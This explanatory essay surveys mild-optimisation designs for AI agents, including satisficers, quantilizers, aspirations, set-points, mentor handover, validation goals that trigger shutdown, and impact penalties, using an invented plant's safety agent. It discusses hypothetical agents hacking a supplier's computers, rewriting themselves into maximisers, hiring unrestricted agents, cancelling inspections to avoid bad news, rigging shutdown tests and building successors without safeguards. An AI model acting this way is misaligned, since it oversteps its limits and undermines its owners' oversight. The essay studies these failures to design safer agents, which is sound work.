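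Still, a bounded goal may be so easy to meet that the agent never considers the bizarre plans. An agent that has to make one paperclip and has a paperclip machine next to it will probably use the machine, since that is much more direct than taking over a country first. The plant's agent needs only a valve, a generator and a flood barrier to get the risk below 1 in 100,000, and these are among the first things any planner would consider.

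A commenter on Armstrong's post turned this thought into a definition. A satisficer has a measure of how good a plan is, a threshold, and an order in which it considers plans, and it takes the first plan over the threshold. It is "well-behaved" if it considers plans that involve little effort and harm before plans that involve a lot. A well-behaved satisficer that has to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains very early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get there.

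This is probably the best defence of satisficing, but it depends on how the agent orders its plans. Somebody has to supply a measure of effort and harm, which brings back the difficulty of assigning a value to everything. Another commenter points out that an extra, terrible step may hardly change the effort a plan takes. "Make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill everyone" could then be close together in the search order, and the agent would take whichever it found first.

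The defence also depends on the threshold being easy to meet. If the owners set a limit of 1 in 10 billion, the agent has to deal with eight causes, some of which nobody has thought of yet. Ordinary maintenance won't be enough, and the agent will search much further down its list of plans before it finds one that passes.

An opponent can have the same effect. Suppose a determined saboteur starts work in June and raises the chance of sabotage from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. The agent that had stopped after three causes is now far over its risk limit. Because it settles for a plan only if that plan keeps the risk within the limit, it will go through its plans until one of them stops the saboteur, however drastic that plan is.

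Armstrong would like the threshold to depend on how hard the goal is to reach, so that an agent would give up if it could succeed only by upsetting everything around it. People often adjust their thresholds in this way. Artinger and Gigerenzer studied 628 used-car dealers and found that most of them set a price in the middle of the range for comparable cars, then lowered it by about 3 per cent if the car hadn't sold after 24 days. But a dealer who lowers the price loses a little money, while a plant agent that relaxes its limit accepts more danger. Armstrong also says that a proper satisficer would not effectively resist an agent trying to defeat its goal. Such a satisficer would be harmless to other people but would protect the plant poorly against a saboteur. When no acceptable plan is left, the agent should probably hand the problem to the owners, who can decide whether to stop production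 or live with the higher risk.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong had earlier made a more surprising argument, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Suppose a satisficer can rewrite its own program. One thing it could do is turn itself into a maximiser of the same utility U and let the maximiser get on with the job. In expected utility this should be at least as good as remaining a satisficer:

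E[U | an agent maximises U] ≥ E[U | an agent satisfices U]

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So if a satisficer could reach its threshold by some complicated strategy, it could also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximiser that carries out the strategy. For an agent that is good at improving itself, the rewrite may be easier. Armstrong concludes that unless the designers reliably rule this out, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

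The title claims more than the argument proves. A satisficer that already has an acceptable plan gains nothing by its own standard from a better one, so it is indifferent to rewriting itself. It might do so, just as it might choose any other plan that passes, but it has a definite reason to only when it would otherwise miss its threshold.

A commenter found a case where that happens. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show where the host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows she will accept the nine because that meets her threshold, so her expected prize is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for ten, which makes the expected prize (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, so Sally's only acceptable option before the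 toss is to become a maximiser.

The same thing could happen at the plant. Suppose half of all years are stormy, and the agent can't get the risk in a stormy year below 1.5 in 100,000. In a calm year it could get the risk down to 0.2 in 100,000, but it stops as soon as it reaches the limit of 1 in 100,000. Its average risk is then 1.25 in 100,000, which is over the limit. If it maximised safety in calm years, its average risk would be within the limit, at 0.85 in 100,000.

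But the agent can fix this without becoming a maximiser. It only needs a plan that gets the risk down to 0.5 in 100,000 in calm years, which brings the average to exactly 1. If it chooses a whole plan in January, with a rule for each kind of year, it can choose that one. The difficulty in both examples arises because the agent applies its threshold afresh at every step. Several people in the discussion pointed out that Sally could have decided before the show to refuse the nine paperclips. Armstrong thought a satisficer that plans ahead would therefore behave like a maximiser, but one commenter replied that it would still be free to choose any strategy that meets its threshold.

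Armstrong's inequality holds only if the maximiser has the same utility function as the satisficer and is at least as competent. The rewrite must also take few resources and succeed, and other agents must not treat a maximiser worse than a satisficer. That last condition would very likely fail at a real plant, because any sensible owner who found that the agent had rewritten itself would shut it down.

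A satisficer that can't change its own program may still be able to build or hire another agent. At the plant, it might instruct a contractor's AI to make accidents as unlikely as possible. This could easily be the simplest plan that gets under the limit. The satisficer would then have nothing more to do, but the contractor's AI would go on to the supplier and the trade ministry. So the owners need to control which agents the satisficer can build or hire, as well as how it can change itself.

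### What happens when we shuffle the goals

A theorem about power-seeking also applies to satisficers. The original 2021 result by Turner and colleagues covered only agents that choose the best option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to most agents that optimize less thoroughly.

In their simplest example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can get either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximiser chooses death only in the two where death gets the 10.

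A satisficer in their sense picks at random among the options that reach its threshold. With a threshold of 3, it does this:

| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Options that pass | Chance of staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death, cherry | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death, apple | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Death, cherry | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Death, apple | 1/2 |
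| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry, apple | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry, apple | 1 |

The satisficer favours staying alive in two cases, has no preference in four and never favours death. If we raise the threshold to 7, only the outcome worth 10 passes, and the satisficer stays alive in four cases and dies in two, as the maximiser does. At either threshold, its chance of staying alive averages two-thirds over the six assignments.

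The general theorem compares two sets of options, A and B. A way of making decisions is retargetable n times from A to B if, whenever it favours A, there are n ways of swapping its utilities that make it favour B instead, and all the resulting assignments are different. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all the assignments we can reach by swapping,

number that favour B ≥ n × number that favour A

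The proof matches each assignment that favours A with n assignments that favour B. No two assignments that favour A share a partner, so at least n times as many assignments favour B. In Pac-Man, n is 2, because there are two ways of staying alive and one of dying. If B contained 500 copies of A, n would be 500. Staying alive and keeping options open usually lead to the larger set, so the paper describes the result as a tendency to seek power.

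Turner and Tadepalli prove this for any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. That includes agents that seek the lowest utility, agents that pick the best of a few random options, and quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution. The theorem doesn't apply to something that always does the same thing, such as a trip that opens a relief valve at 17 bar, because changing the utilities can't redirect it. They suspect that more capable AI systems will generally be easier to redirect. For example, DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward could not have sent it to another room.

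The plant's owners know their agent's utility function, so counting shuffled versions of it can't tell them what the agent will do. Thorstad's objection to the 2021 theorem, that we learn little about the agent we actually have by shuffling its values, applies here too. Turner and Tadepalli also write that they don't currently see how to apply the theorem to an environment with infinitely many states that the agent observes only in part. A real plant is much more like that than like Pac-Man. In a later post, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner called the conventional worries about utility maximisation "subtly misguided" and admitted he had been afraid that sharing the result would make them worse.

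The theorem does undermine the hope that satisficing protects by itself, whatever the goal. A related worry about the plant doesn't depend on shuffling. Suppose that for every acceptable plan that stays on site, there are ten that reach beyond it. A satisficer that picks at random then stays on site only 1 time in 11. If reviewers could catch nine out of ten of the far-reaching plans without rejecting any local ones, it would stay on site half the time. But the ratio depends on how the agent comes up with its plans, and in a real system it may be nothing like ten to one. An agent that considers easy plans first might never produce the far-reaching ones.

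### How sure must the agent be?

The limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to the agent's estimate of the risk, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the agent has dealt with three causes and calculates a remaining risk of 1.11 in 1,000,000, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its model of the plant is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. Its overall probability of an accident is then

0.99 × 0.00000111 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000111

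or 1.11 in 100,000, slightly over the limit. The doubt about the model contributes nine times as much as all the known causes together. So the agent has to go on checking its model, perhaps by testing sensors or asking the supplier for records.

The agent may stop checking once the chance of a bad model falls below about 0.89 per cent, because the overall risk is then under the limit. But a stricter limit requires much more checking. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, the chance of a bad model would have to be below 1 in 10,000, even if the agent had dealt with every cause on its list. The agent would then have good reason to investigate the people who calibrated the sensors, and whoever trained those people.

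A seemingly harmless change of wording can remove the stopping point. If the manager tells the agent to make certain that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, "the risk is below the limit" becomes a new yes-or-no goal, and the agent can keep checking forever, like Bostrom's paperclip agent. To avoid this, the manager has to specify how confident the agent must be, for instance 99 per cent, and that figure has to account for the agent's uncertainty about its own model.

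Another natural wording, that the estimated risk must stay below the limit all year, causes the opposite problem. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that an agent with this kind of requirement could blind itself or turn itself off as soon as its estimate fell below the limit. With no new information, the estimate would never get worse.

Suppose the plant's estimate is 0.9 in 100,000 and an inspection is due. There is a 10 per cent chance that the inspection will find a fault and raise the estimate to 5 in 100,000. Otherwise the estimate will fall to about 0.44 in 100,000. The agent is certain to stay under the limit if it cancels the inspection, but has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding it if the inspection goes ahead. It therefore has an incentive to avoid information, whereas the original maximiser had an incentive to gather more than anyone needed. The owners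 can prevent this by setting the inspection schedule themselves and requiring the agent to find a new acceptable plan after each inspection, without counting a bad result against it.

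## How should the agent choose among plans that are all good enough?

With a risk limit of 1 in 100,000, the plant's agent may stop after dealing with the flood, but it may also go on to break into the transformer supplier's computers. The limit determines which plans are good enough, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing among them. If the rule is to pick the safest plan, the agent is a maximiser again and the limit has made no difference.

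Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the behaviour the owners want. A mild optimiser that has to paint one car pink paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Mild optimisation is different from having few side effects, because an AI could also try to push its side effects down to the twentieth decimal place, and in doing so it might find any flaw in how its designers measure them.

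An agent's mildness also has to carry over to the agents it builds. Arbital calls satisficing "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", because a satisficer may be as willing to build a maximiser as to build another satisficer. Ideally, designers could set how hard an agent tries, and any agent it built would have the same setting.

### Choosing at random from what operators would do

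The best-known proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer needs a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the plans that experienced operators might choose and how likely they are to choose each one. It ranks these plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities.

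Suppose the plant's operators choose among five plans with the probabilities in the second column. The last plan is the disastrous one, and they would choose it once in a million times.

| Plan | Operators | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New valves | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New valves and backup power | 9% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
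| New valves, backup power and flood barrier | 0.9999% | 9.999% | 99.99% | 0 |
| All of these, and break into the supplier's computers | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |

Each plan in the table leaves less accident risk than the one above it, so a maximiser breaks into the supplier's computers. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so only 1 time in 10,000, and otherwise builds the flood barrier, which meets the risk limit. Its behaviour depends on q, ranging from imitating the operators when q is 1 to always breaking in, as the maximiser does, when q is 1 in a million.

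The proof that this limits harm is short. Let D(a) be the probability that the operators choose plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The plans it keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. A plan that straddles the cut-off gets less than that, and a plan below the cut-off gets nothing. So for every plan

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

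Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does and that nobody wrote into the objective. As long as c(a) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up the results:

the sum, over all plans, of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1 / q) × the sum, over all plans, of D(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the operators', or 100 times when q = 0.01. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected utility.

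With the quantilizer, the owners don't have to name the harm, which a cost term would require. It avoids the supplier's computers because operators hardly ever break into them. MIRI's example is a share-trading AI whose objective has no term for causing a market crash.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows why it matters that hidden harm can't be negative. Suppose the operators' ambitious plans each do $1 million of unrecorded harm, but their routine work brings enough unrecorded benefit to make their average harm zero. The quantilizer keeps only the ambitious plans, so it does the harm without the benefits that offset it. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only pure imitation of the operators has any guarantee. If the possible harm has a limit but the possible benefit has none, either imitation or full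 maximisation has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer between the two does worse.

### Where the guarantee runs out

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the plant's agent chooses a plan every morning instead of once a year, and each choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Over 365 days, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3.6 per cent.

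The problem is worse if a disaster requires several steps that are each fairly ordinary. Suppose it takes three steps, on three different days, and operators take each one independently 1 time in 100, so they complete all three once in a million times. If each step ranks highest on its day, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all of them with certainty. It can make each step at most 100 times as likely as operators do, but over three days that can make the whole sequence 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely. The owners could avoid this by making the agent choose a whole year's plan at once, but with ten options a day there are 10^365 such plans, far too many to rank.

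The owners also need a source for the trusted distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers training a generative model on what people do, since nobody knows how to write the distribution down directly. The guarantee then applies to the model's probabilities, not the operators'. If operators would produce the disastrous plan once in a million times but the model would produce it once in 10,000, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose it as often as 1 time in 100. Such an error is hard to detect. To be 95 per cent confident that the model's rate is below one in a million, testers would have to examine about 3 million of its plans without finding a disastrous one.

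Tasks that no operator has done are harder still. Suppose the plant is in danger from a cause nobody had thought of, and an operator would come up with the right response once in 10 million times. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses that response at most once in 100,000 times. If the owners reduce q to 1 in 10 million so that the agent can choose it reliably, the upper limit on the probability of the disastrous plan rises to 10, which rules nothing out because probabilities never exceed 1. Arbital raises a similar concern about the long run, that a quantilizer will tend to fall short of a good future if that future is very improbable under current conditions.

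A satisficer tends to delegate to a maximiser, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if operators rarely would. This protection weakens as delegation becomes common. An operator in 2026 might well ask an AI agent to "find every remaining risk at the plant", and a quantilizer trained on that operator's logs could do the same.

### Experiments with milder selection

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, giving each agent a faulty score and comparing the results with what the designer wanted. A car had to get over a hill but was rewarded for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. A pinball player scored points as usual, but the designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points forever. Agents that maximised the faulty scores exploited them. The robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over.

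The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. In the robot game, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than simple imitation of human players, but in the car game and pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The pinball result is surprising because pinball was the only game in which Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned only from recorded games and could only approximate the distribution they were supposed to follow. The experiments are small and old, but they suggest that a quantilizer can avoid the worst failures but may not do better than a good imitator.

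Developers of language models use a close relative of quantilization called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can return an answer only if it is among the n, so the probability of returning it is at most n times the probability of the model writing it in one try. Best-of-100 therefore makes no answer more than 100 times as likely, which is the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. As n grows, the system becomes more likely to find bad answers that the scorer rates highly.

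One remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks among the candidates at random but favours those with higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a variant in which the number of candidates is also random, so the developer has only one setting to tune. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection with 75 candidates on models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Moderately soft selection raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. The paper calls the remedy modest because the best setting depended on the kind of error in the scorer and on whether the aim was more safe completions or fewer violations.

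*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that are unlike the model's typical ones. At the plant, an unusual plan would need a much higher initial score to be chosen. This protects against scoring errors on unusual plans, but not on ordinary ones.

### Giving the agent a range to aim for

An agent with an aspiration tries to bring an expected result into a target range. Researchers in the SatisfIA project have developed this approach for agents that plan. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent whose user chooses several quantities and specifies which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score. The paper's example is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most 1 euro each.

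The agent updates its range after every step. Suppose the plant's agent should use between 14 and 18 crew hours on the valve this month, on average. It starts with an inspection that takes 4 hours and has a 3 in 4 chance of finding the valve sound. Afterwards, depending on what the agent chooses, the remaining work can take anything from 0 to 16 hours if the valve is sound, and from 8 to 40 hours if it is worn. The lowest and highest averages it can achieve are therefore

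4 + 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 6 hours

4 + 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 40 = 26 hours

The middle of the target range, 16 hours, lies halfway between these. So the agent aims for the halfway point in each case, which is 8 further hours if the valve is sound and 24 if it is worn. The average comes out right:

4 + 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 24 = 16 hours

The agent also keeps the width of the original range, so it now aims for 6 to 10 hours with a sound valve or 22 to 26 with a worn one. If a range that wide didn't fit within what was still possible, the agent would shrink it.

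Dima and colleagues then have the agent pick several candidate actions, some above its target and some below, and choose among them at random with probabilities that keep the average in range. Suppose the valve is worn and the only jobs available are a clean that takes 8 hours and a replacement that takes 40. The agent can toss a fair coin to choose between them, because the average is then 24 hours, which is in range.

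They prove that the expected totals will end up in the acceptable set if that set was reachable at the start and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof also requires that the environment have a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the agent never return to an earlier state. Including the time in each state satisfies the last condition. The invented plant has an endless list of causes, so the proof would apply only to a finite version of it.

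The guarantee covers only averages. An agent that does no work in nine months out of ten and 160 hours in the tenth also averages 16 hours a month. The coin toss may also leave a worn valve in place, because the only target was about hours. The owners could add accident risk as a second quantity, which would rule out some of these plans. Dima and colleagues also use the freedom that a range leaves to favour more conservative actions, which a maximiser can't do because it usually has only one best plan, or a few. But they describe these safety criteria as heuristic, and the proof about averages doesn't extend to them.

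The evidence so far is mostly mathematical. Dima and colleagues confirmed by computer that the preparation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, but that result concerns speed, not safety. Heitzig's wider programme, set out in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (last updated in April 2024), included tests in standard environments and, later, in simulations of autonomous vehicles.

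Commenters on the agenda doubted that avoiding maximisation would help much. One argued that any agent with consistent preferences can be described as maximising something. Heitzig replied that this is trivially true of every program, because we can always invent a function afterwards that gives 1 to whatever the program did and 0 to everything else. For safety, it matters whether the agent actually searches for the highest value of some function. Another commenter said that the real problem is a capable agent with goals that differ from ours, whether or not it maximises. Heitzig answered that people might survive an agent that turned 10 per cent of the world into paperclips, but not one that turned everything into paperclips. He argues that dropping maximisation is necessary to make AI safe, but accepts that it isn't enough.

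### Can a plant be too safe?

An aspiration can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, and Heitzig wants an upper limit on the probability of success. He says the user should ask for a probability well below 100 per cent, because otherwise meeting the aspiration could turn into maximising. This is reasonable for shopping, where few people will mind if an agent with a 95 per cent chance of bringing home the apples didn't try for 99.

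The results are odd for an industrial plant. Suppose the owners want a yearly accident risk between 5 and 10 in a million. Dealing with two causes of accidents leaves a risk of 11.1 in a million, which is too high. Building a flood barrier to deal with a third cause lowers it to 1.11 in a million, which is too low. To land in the range, the agent has to build the barrier with a probability between about 11 and 61 per cent. If it had already built the barrier, it would have a reason to remove it or to do some other job badly, which no owner would want.

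The owners don't object to safety itself. They object to the effort the agent spends on it and to how far it reaches into other people's affairs. It therefore makes more sense to give risk an upper limit only and to put the other limits on effort and resources:

- accident risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year
- no more than 60 crew hours
- no more than $20,000 in purchases
- no messages to anyone who isn't on the list of approved suppliers

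If each of the first three measures takes 20 crew hours, the agent can carry out all three and then has to stop, because it has used its 60 hours. The plant may end up safer than the risk limit requires, but the agent doesn't have to make it less safe. If a saboteur makes the risk limit impossible to meet with 60 hours of work, no plan is acceptable, and the agent has to go back to the owners instead of looking for a more drastic plan.

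The owners also need to keep these limits up to date. An agent that learned to do each job in 5 crew hours could deal with twelve causes in the same 60 hours. That might be harmless if the extra measures are sensors and spare pumps, but the limit would no longer restrict the agent's reach as the owners intended. A limit on hours also works only if it covers every agent and contractor that does the work, and it has to apply to each year separately because an average over many years is too loose.

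### Several needs at once

An agent with a set-point objective, as in the BioBlue tests by Roland Pihlakas and his colleagues, fails if it ends up either above or below the target. The obvious model is the human body, which has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and water content near certain values at the same time.

A simple way to write such an objective is to penalise the square of each distance from its target:

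score = −(x1 − t1)² − (x2 − t2)² − …

Here each x is the current value of one need and each t is its target. Suppose the plant has 60 crew hours a week, with targets of 20 for monitoring, 30 for repairs and 10 for training. If the agent spends 35 hours on monitoring, 20 on repairs and 5 on training, the score is −225 − 100 − 25 = −350. The 15 extra hours of monitoring lower the score in two ways. They incur the same penalty as a 15-hour shortfall, and they take time away from repairs and training. Under the original yes-or-no objective, spending an extra hour on monitoring could never be worse than leaving that hour idle.

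The squares also make it hard to neglect one need for the sake of another. If repairs are 10 hours short and training is 2 hours short, one more hour of repairs raises the score by 100 − 81 = 19, while one more hour of training raises it by only 4 − 1 = 3. The agent therefore works first on whatever is furthest from its target, and meeting one target exactly can't make up for falling far short of another.

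But a set-point doesn't give a maximiser a reason to stop if the quantity is uncertain. Suppose the target is a pressure of 12 bar in tank 2. The expected penalty has two parts:

expected squared distance = (average pressure − 12)² + variance

Once the average is exactly 12, the agent can still raise its score by reducing the variance, which measures how much the pressure fluctuates. It might buy better sensors, then press for a steadier electricity grid, and so end up watching remote variables again. A tolerance of half a bar on either side doesn't help by itself, because the agent can try to raise the probability of staying within it.

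Crew hours are different because the agent can schedule exactly 20 hours of monitoring and be practically certain that it has done so, which leaves nothing to improve. So a set-point works best on something the agent directly controls, such as its own effort. Someone still has to choose the number, and 20 hours may be far too few in a week when the valve is failing.

### Handing over to a mentor

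All these designs can go wrong in situations their designers didn't foresee. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations. The mentor can be a human operator or an AI policy that people already trust.

The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes it has almost nothing to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. The name "golden handcuffs" comes from pay arrangements that make a job too good to leave.

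In theory, the agent considers every world that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Some of these worlds behave normally until a particular event happens for the first time, such as the first message to a government ministry, and then pay −L forever. Nothing in the agent's experience can rule them out if the event has never happened. If the agent thinks such a world has probability p, its expected reward is at most

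(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) × p

The agent hands over when its expected reward falls to −1. With L = 999, that happens once p reaches 0.2 per cent.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for any event that a program can recognise, the agent will never cause it before a mentor does if L is large enough. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. So the agent is well protected against simple kinds of new behaviour, but preventing a catastrophe that takes a long program to recognise could require an impossibly large L.

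Their other main theorem shows that this caution doesn't stop the agent from learning. Besides handing over when it expects bad results, the agent lets a mentor take over at random moments, with a probability of about 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. In the long run, it does about as well as its best mentor or better at nearly every step. Ignoring constant factors, the number of exceptions grows only slightly faster than the number of steps raised to the power of two-thirds (a million steps raised to that power is 10,000). The expected number of handovers for safety reasons stays finite however long the agent runs, although it increases with L.

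At the plant, the agent would leave the supplier's computers alone as long as no mentor had ever broken into them and L was large enough. If a mentor caused an event, the protection against it would gradually weaken. If L is 1,000 times the minimum the theorem requires for an event, the theorem guarantees that the agent won't cause that event until it has already happened about 36 times. A harmful shortcut that operators take every week would therefore soon become available to the agent.

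Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limitations. No computer could run the agent exactly as they define it, and it still needs testing in practice. It can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it would hand control to the mentor before trying a new and better way to protect the plant, as well as before breaking into anything. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which the mentor might be unable to stop. The mentor must also be safe. When something happens for the first time at a plant, the human operator may be as unsure what to do as the agent, though the operator needs to know only one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

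### Testing the goal and shutting down

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes a different way to notice trouble. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. The proposal borrows from machine learning, where developers hold some data back from training to check that a model has learned something general. The owners would likewise describe what they want in more detail than the planner should need, and hold back part of the description as a validation goal.

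For an AI that has to bring someone coffee, the main goal might be a hot cup on the desk within five minutes. The validation goal might be that the AI makes no loud noises, the number of people in the house stays the same, and the AI uses the kitchen kettle. At the plant, the main goal could be an accident risk below 1 in 100,000, and the validation goal could cover purchases, power use, messages to outsiders and access to private data. A plan that involved the supplier's computers would then meet the main goal but not the validation goal.

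The check works only if the planner doesn't know about it. An agent that knows will plan to get past it. The owners can also spoil the check by repeatedly rewriting the main goal until some plan passes, because they are then using the validation goal for training.

The post therefore suggests building the check into the agent's own goal, so that the agent pursues the main goal if it is correctly specified and otherwise shuts down. To find out whether it is, the agent works out what it would plan if it cared only about the main goal and didn't know about any check, then compares that plan with the validation goal. It has to treat the answer as a fact it can discover but not change, much as a patient doesn't tamper with a medical test because the result is needed to decide on treatment. As a precaution, shutting down has a higher utility than continuing, so an agent that did manage to rig the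 test would do so in favour of shutting down.

One commenter questioned whether the agent could be indifferent to the test result. If it prefers carrying out a plan to shutting down, it seems to have a reason to make the plan pass, and if it prefers shutting down, a reason to make the plan fail. The author replied that the agent may prefer one result and still want an honest test, because it needs the information. This reply works if the goal has exactly the intended form, but the author also says in the post that specifying this kind of belief in an advanced AI could be very difficult. If the plant's protections depend on the agent, shutting down would also weaken them, so the owners would need someone ready to take over.

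Another commenter pointed out that a clever solution and a harmful loophole can look alike, since both are unexpected. Suppose the owners add "uses only the usual contractor" to the validation goal because they expect the agent to do that, although they don't care which contractor it uses. The agent will then shut down when it finds a better contractor. To avoid this, the owners should include only things they actually want in the validation goal.

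### What the owners must supply

Each design needs something from the owners before the agent starts work, and fails in its own way if they get it wrong.

| Design | What the owners must supply | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution of plans, a way to rank them, and a fraction q | The agent becomes up to 1/q times as likely to choose a disastrous plan that the distribution contains |
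| Aspirations | Quantities to measure, acceptable ranges, and an accurate model of the plant | The real averages fall outside the ranges |
| Set-points | A list of needs and a target for each | The agent holds a need at the wrong value or ignores one that isn't listed |
| Golden Handcuffs | At least one safe mentor and a value for L | The agent learns harmful habits, acts when it should hand over, or hands over too often |
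| Validation goal | A second description of what the owners want, which the planner can't take into account | A harmful plan passes, or the agent shuts down over a good one |

An established plant has years of operating logs and several experienced operators, so its owners could fairly easily supply a trusted distribution or a mentor for routine work. Neither would help much with a cause of accidents that nobody has seen before. A limit of 60 crew hours would still apply, because the owners can set it without knowing the cause.

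The owners could also combine the designs by restricting a quantilizer to plans within the limits on hours and money, then checking its choice against a validation goal. If the quantilizer chooses a disastrous plan at most 1 time in 10,000 and the check catches nine out of ten such plans, at most 1 choice in 100,000 leads to disaster. But both safeguards could miss the same problem. If operators have never thought of a supplier's email as private, their logs may include cases of reading it, and the people who write the validation goal may forget to forbid it.

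## Can the agent be limited by how much it changes in the world?

Limits on crew hours, purchases and messages cover only what the owners thought to limit. Researchers have tried to design a more general limit, called an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score for any large change it makes to the world. Breaking into the supplier's computers would then count against the agent even if nobody had thought to forbid it. The penalty could also give the agent a reason to stop, because each further safety measure adds less safety than the one before but may disturb the world just as much.

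### Subtracting for change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent this utility function:

U = u − μR

Here u is the ordinary goal, R measures the agent's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The goal u needs an upper limit, because otherwise an enormous scheme could gain enough to outweigh any penalty. With a limit, the agent never accepts a penalty larger than the most it could gain. The plant's safety goal already has an upper limit of 1, and its expected utility starts at 0.99888889, so the agent would accept a total penalty of at most about 0.00111.

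Impact also needs a baseline, the course of events against which to measure it. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X means that the signal got through, one possible measure is

R = the maximum, over all descriptions w, of |P(w | X) − P(w | not X)|

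Each w describes the world using many variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The owners needn't care about any of the variables. The hope is that an agent couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

Every action has some effect, and a few have large ones by chance. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently, and swings the election. They count this as low impact because the AI couldn't have predicted it. Arbital's *Low impact* questions whether unpredictability should excuse an effect, since an agent might release a poison without knowing whom it would hurt. But if the measure counts every causal influence, all actions may have the maximum impact, and the penalty would then no longer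 affect the agent's choice. An AI with a simple model of the world could behave well in training and discover only later that all its actions have the same impact.

### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of one state from another is the highest expected value of γ^N that any plan can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. It is 0 if no plan can get there. The relative reachability penalty is

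(1 / number of states) × the sum, over all states s, of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(now, s), 0)

Suppose flood water can enter the plant's control room through a service tunnel. The agent can either close a steel gate in the tunnel or fill the tunnel with concrete. Any change takes a day, but nobody can remove the concrete once it is in place. Let γ be 0.9.

| State to reach | From an open tunnel (baseline) | After closing the gate | After pouring concrete |
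|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gated | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Filled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

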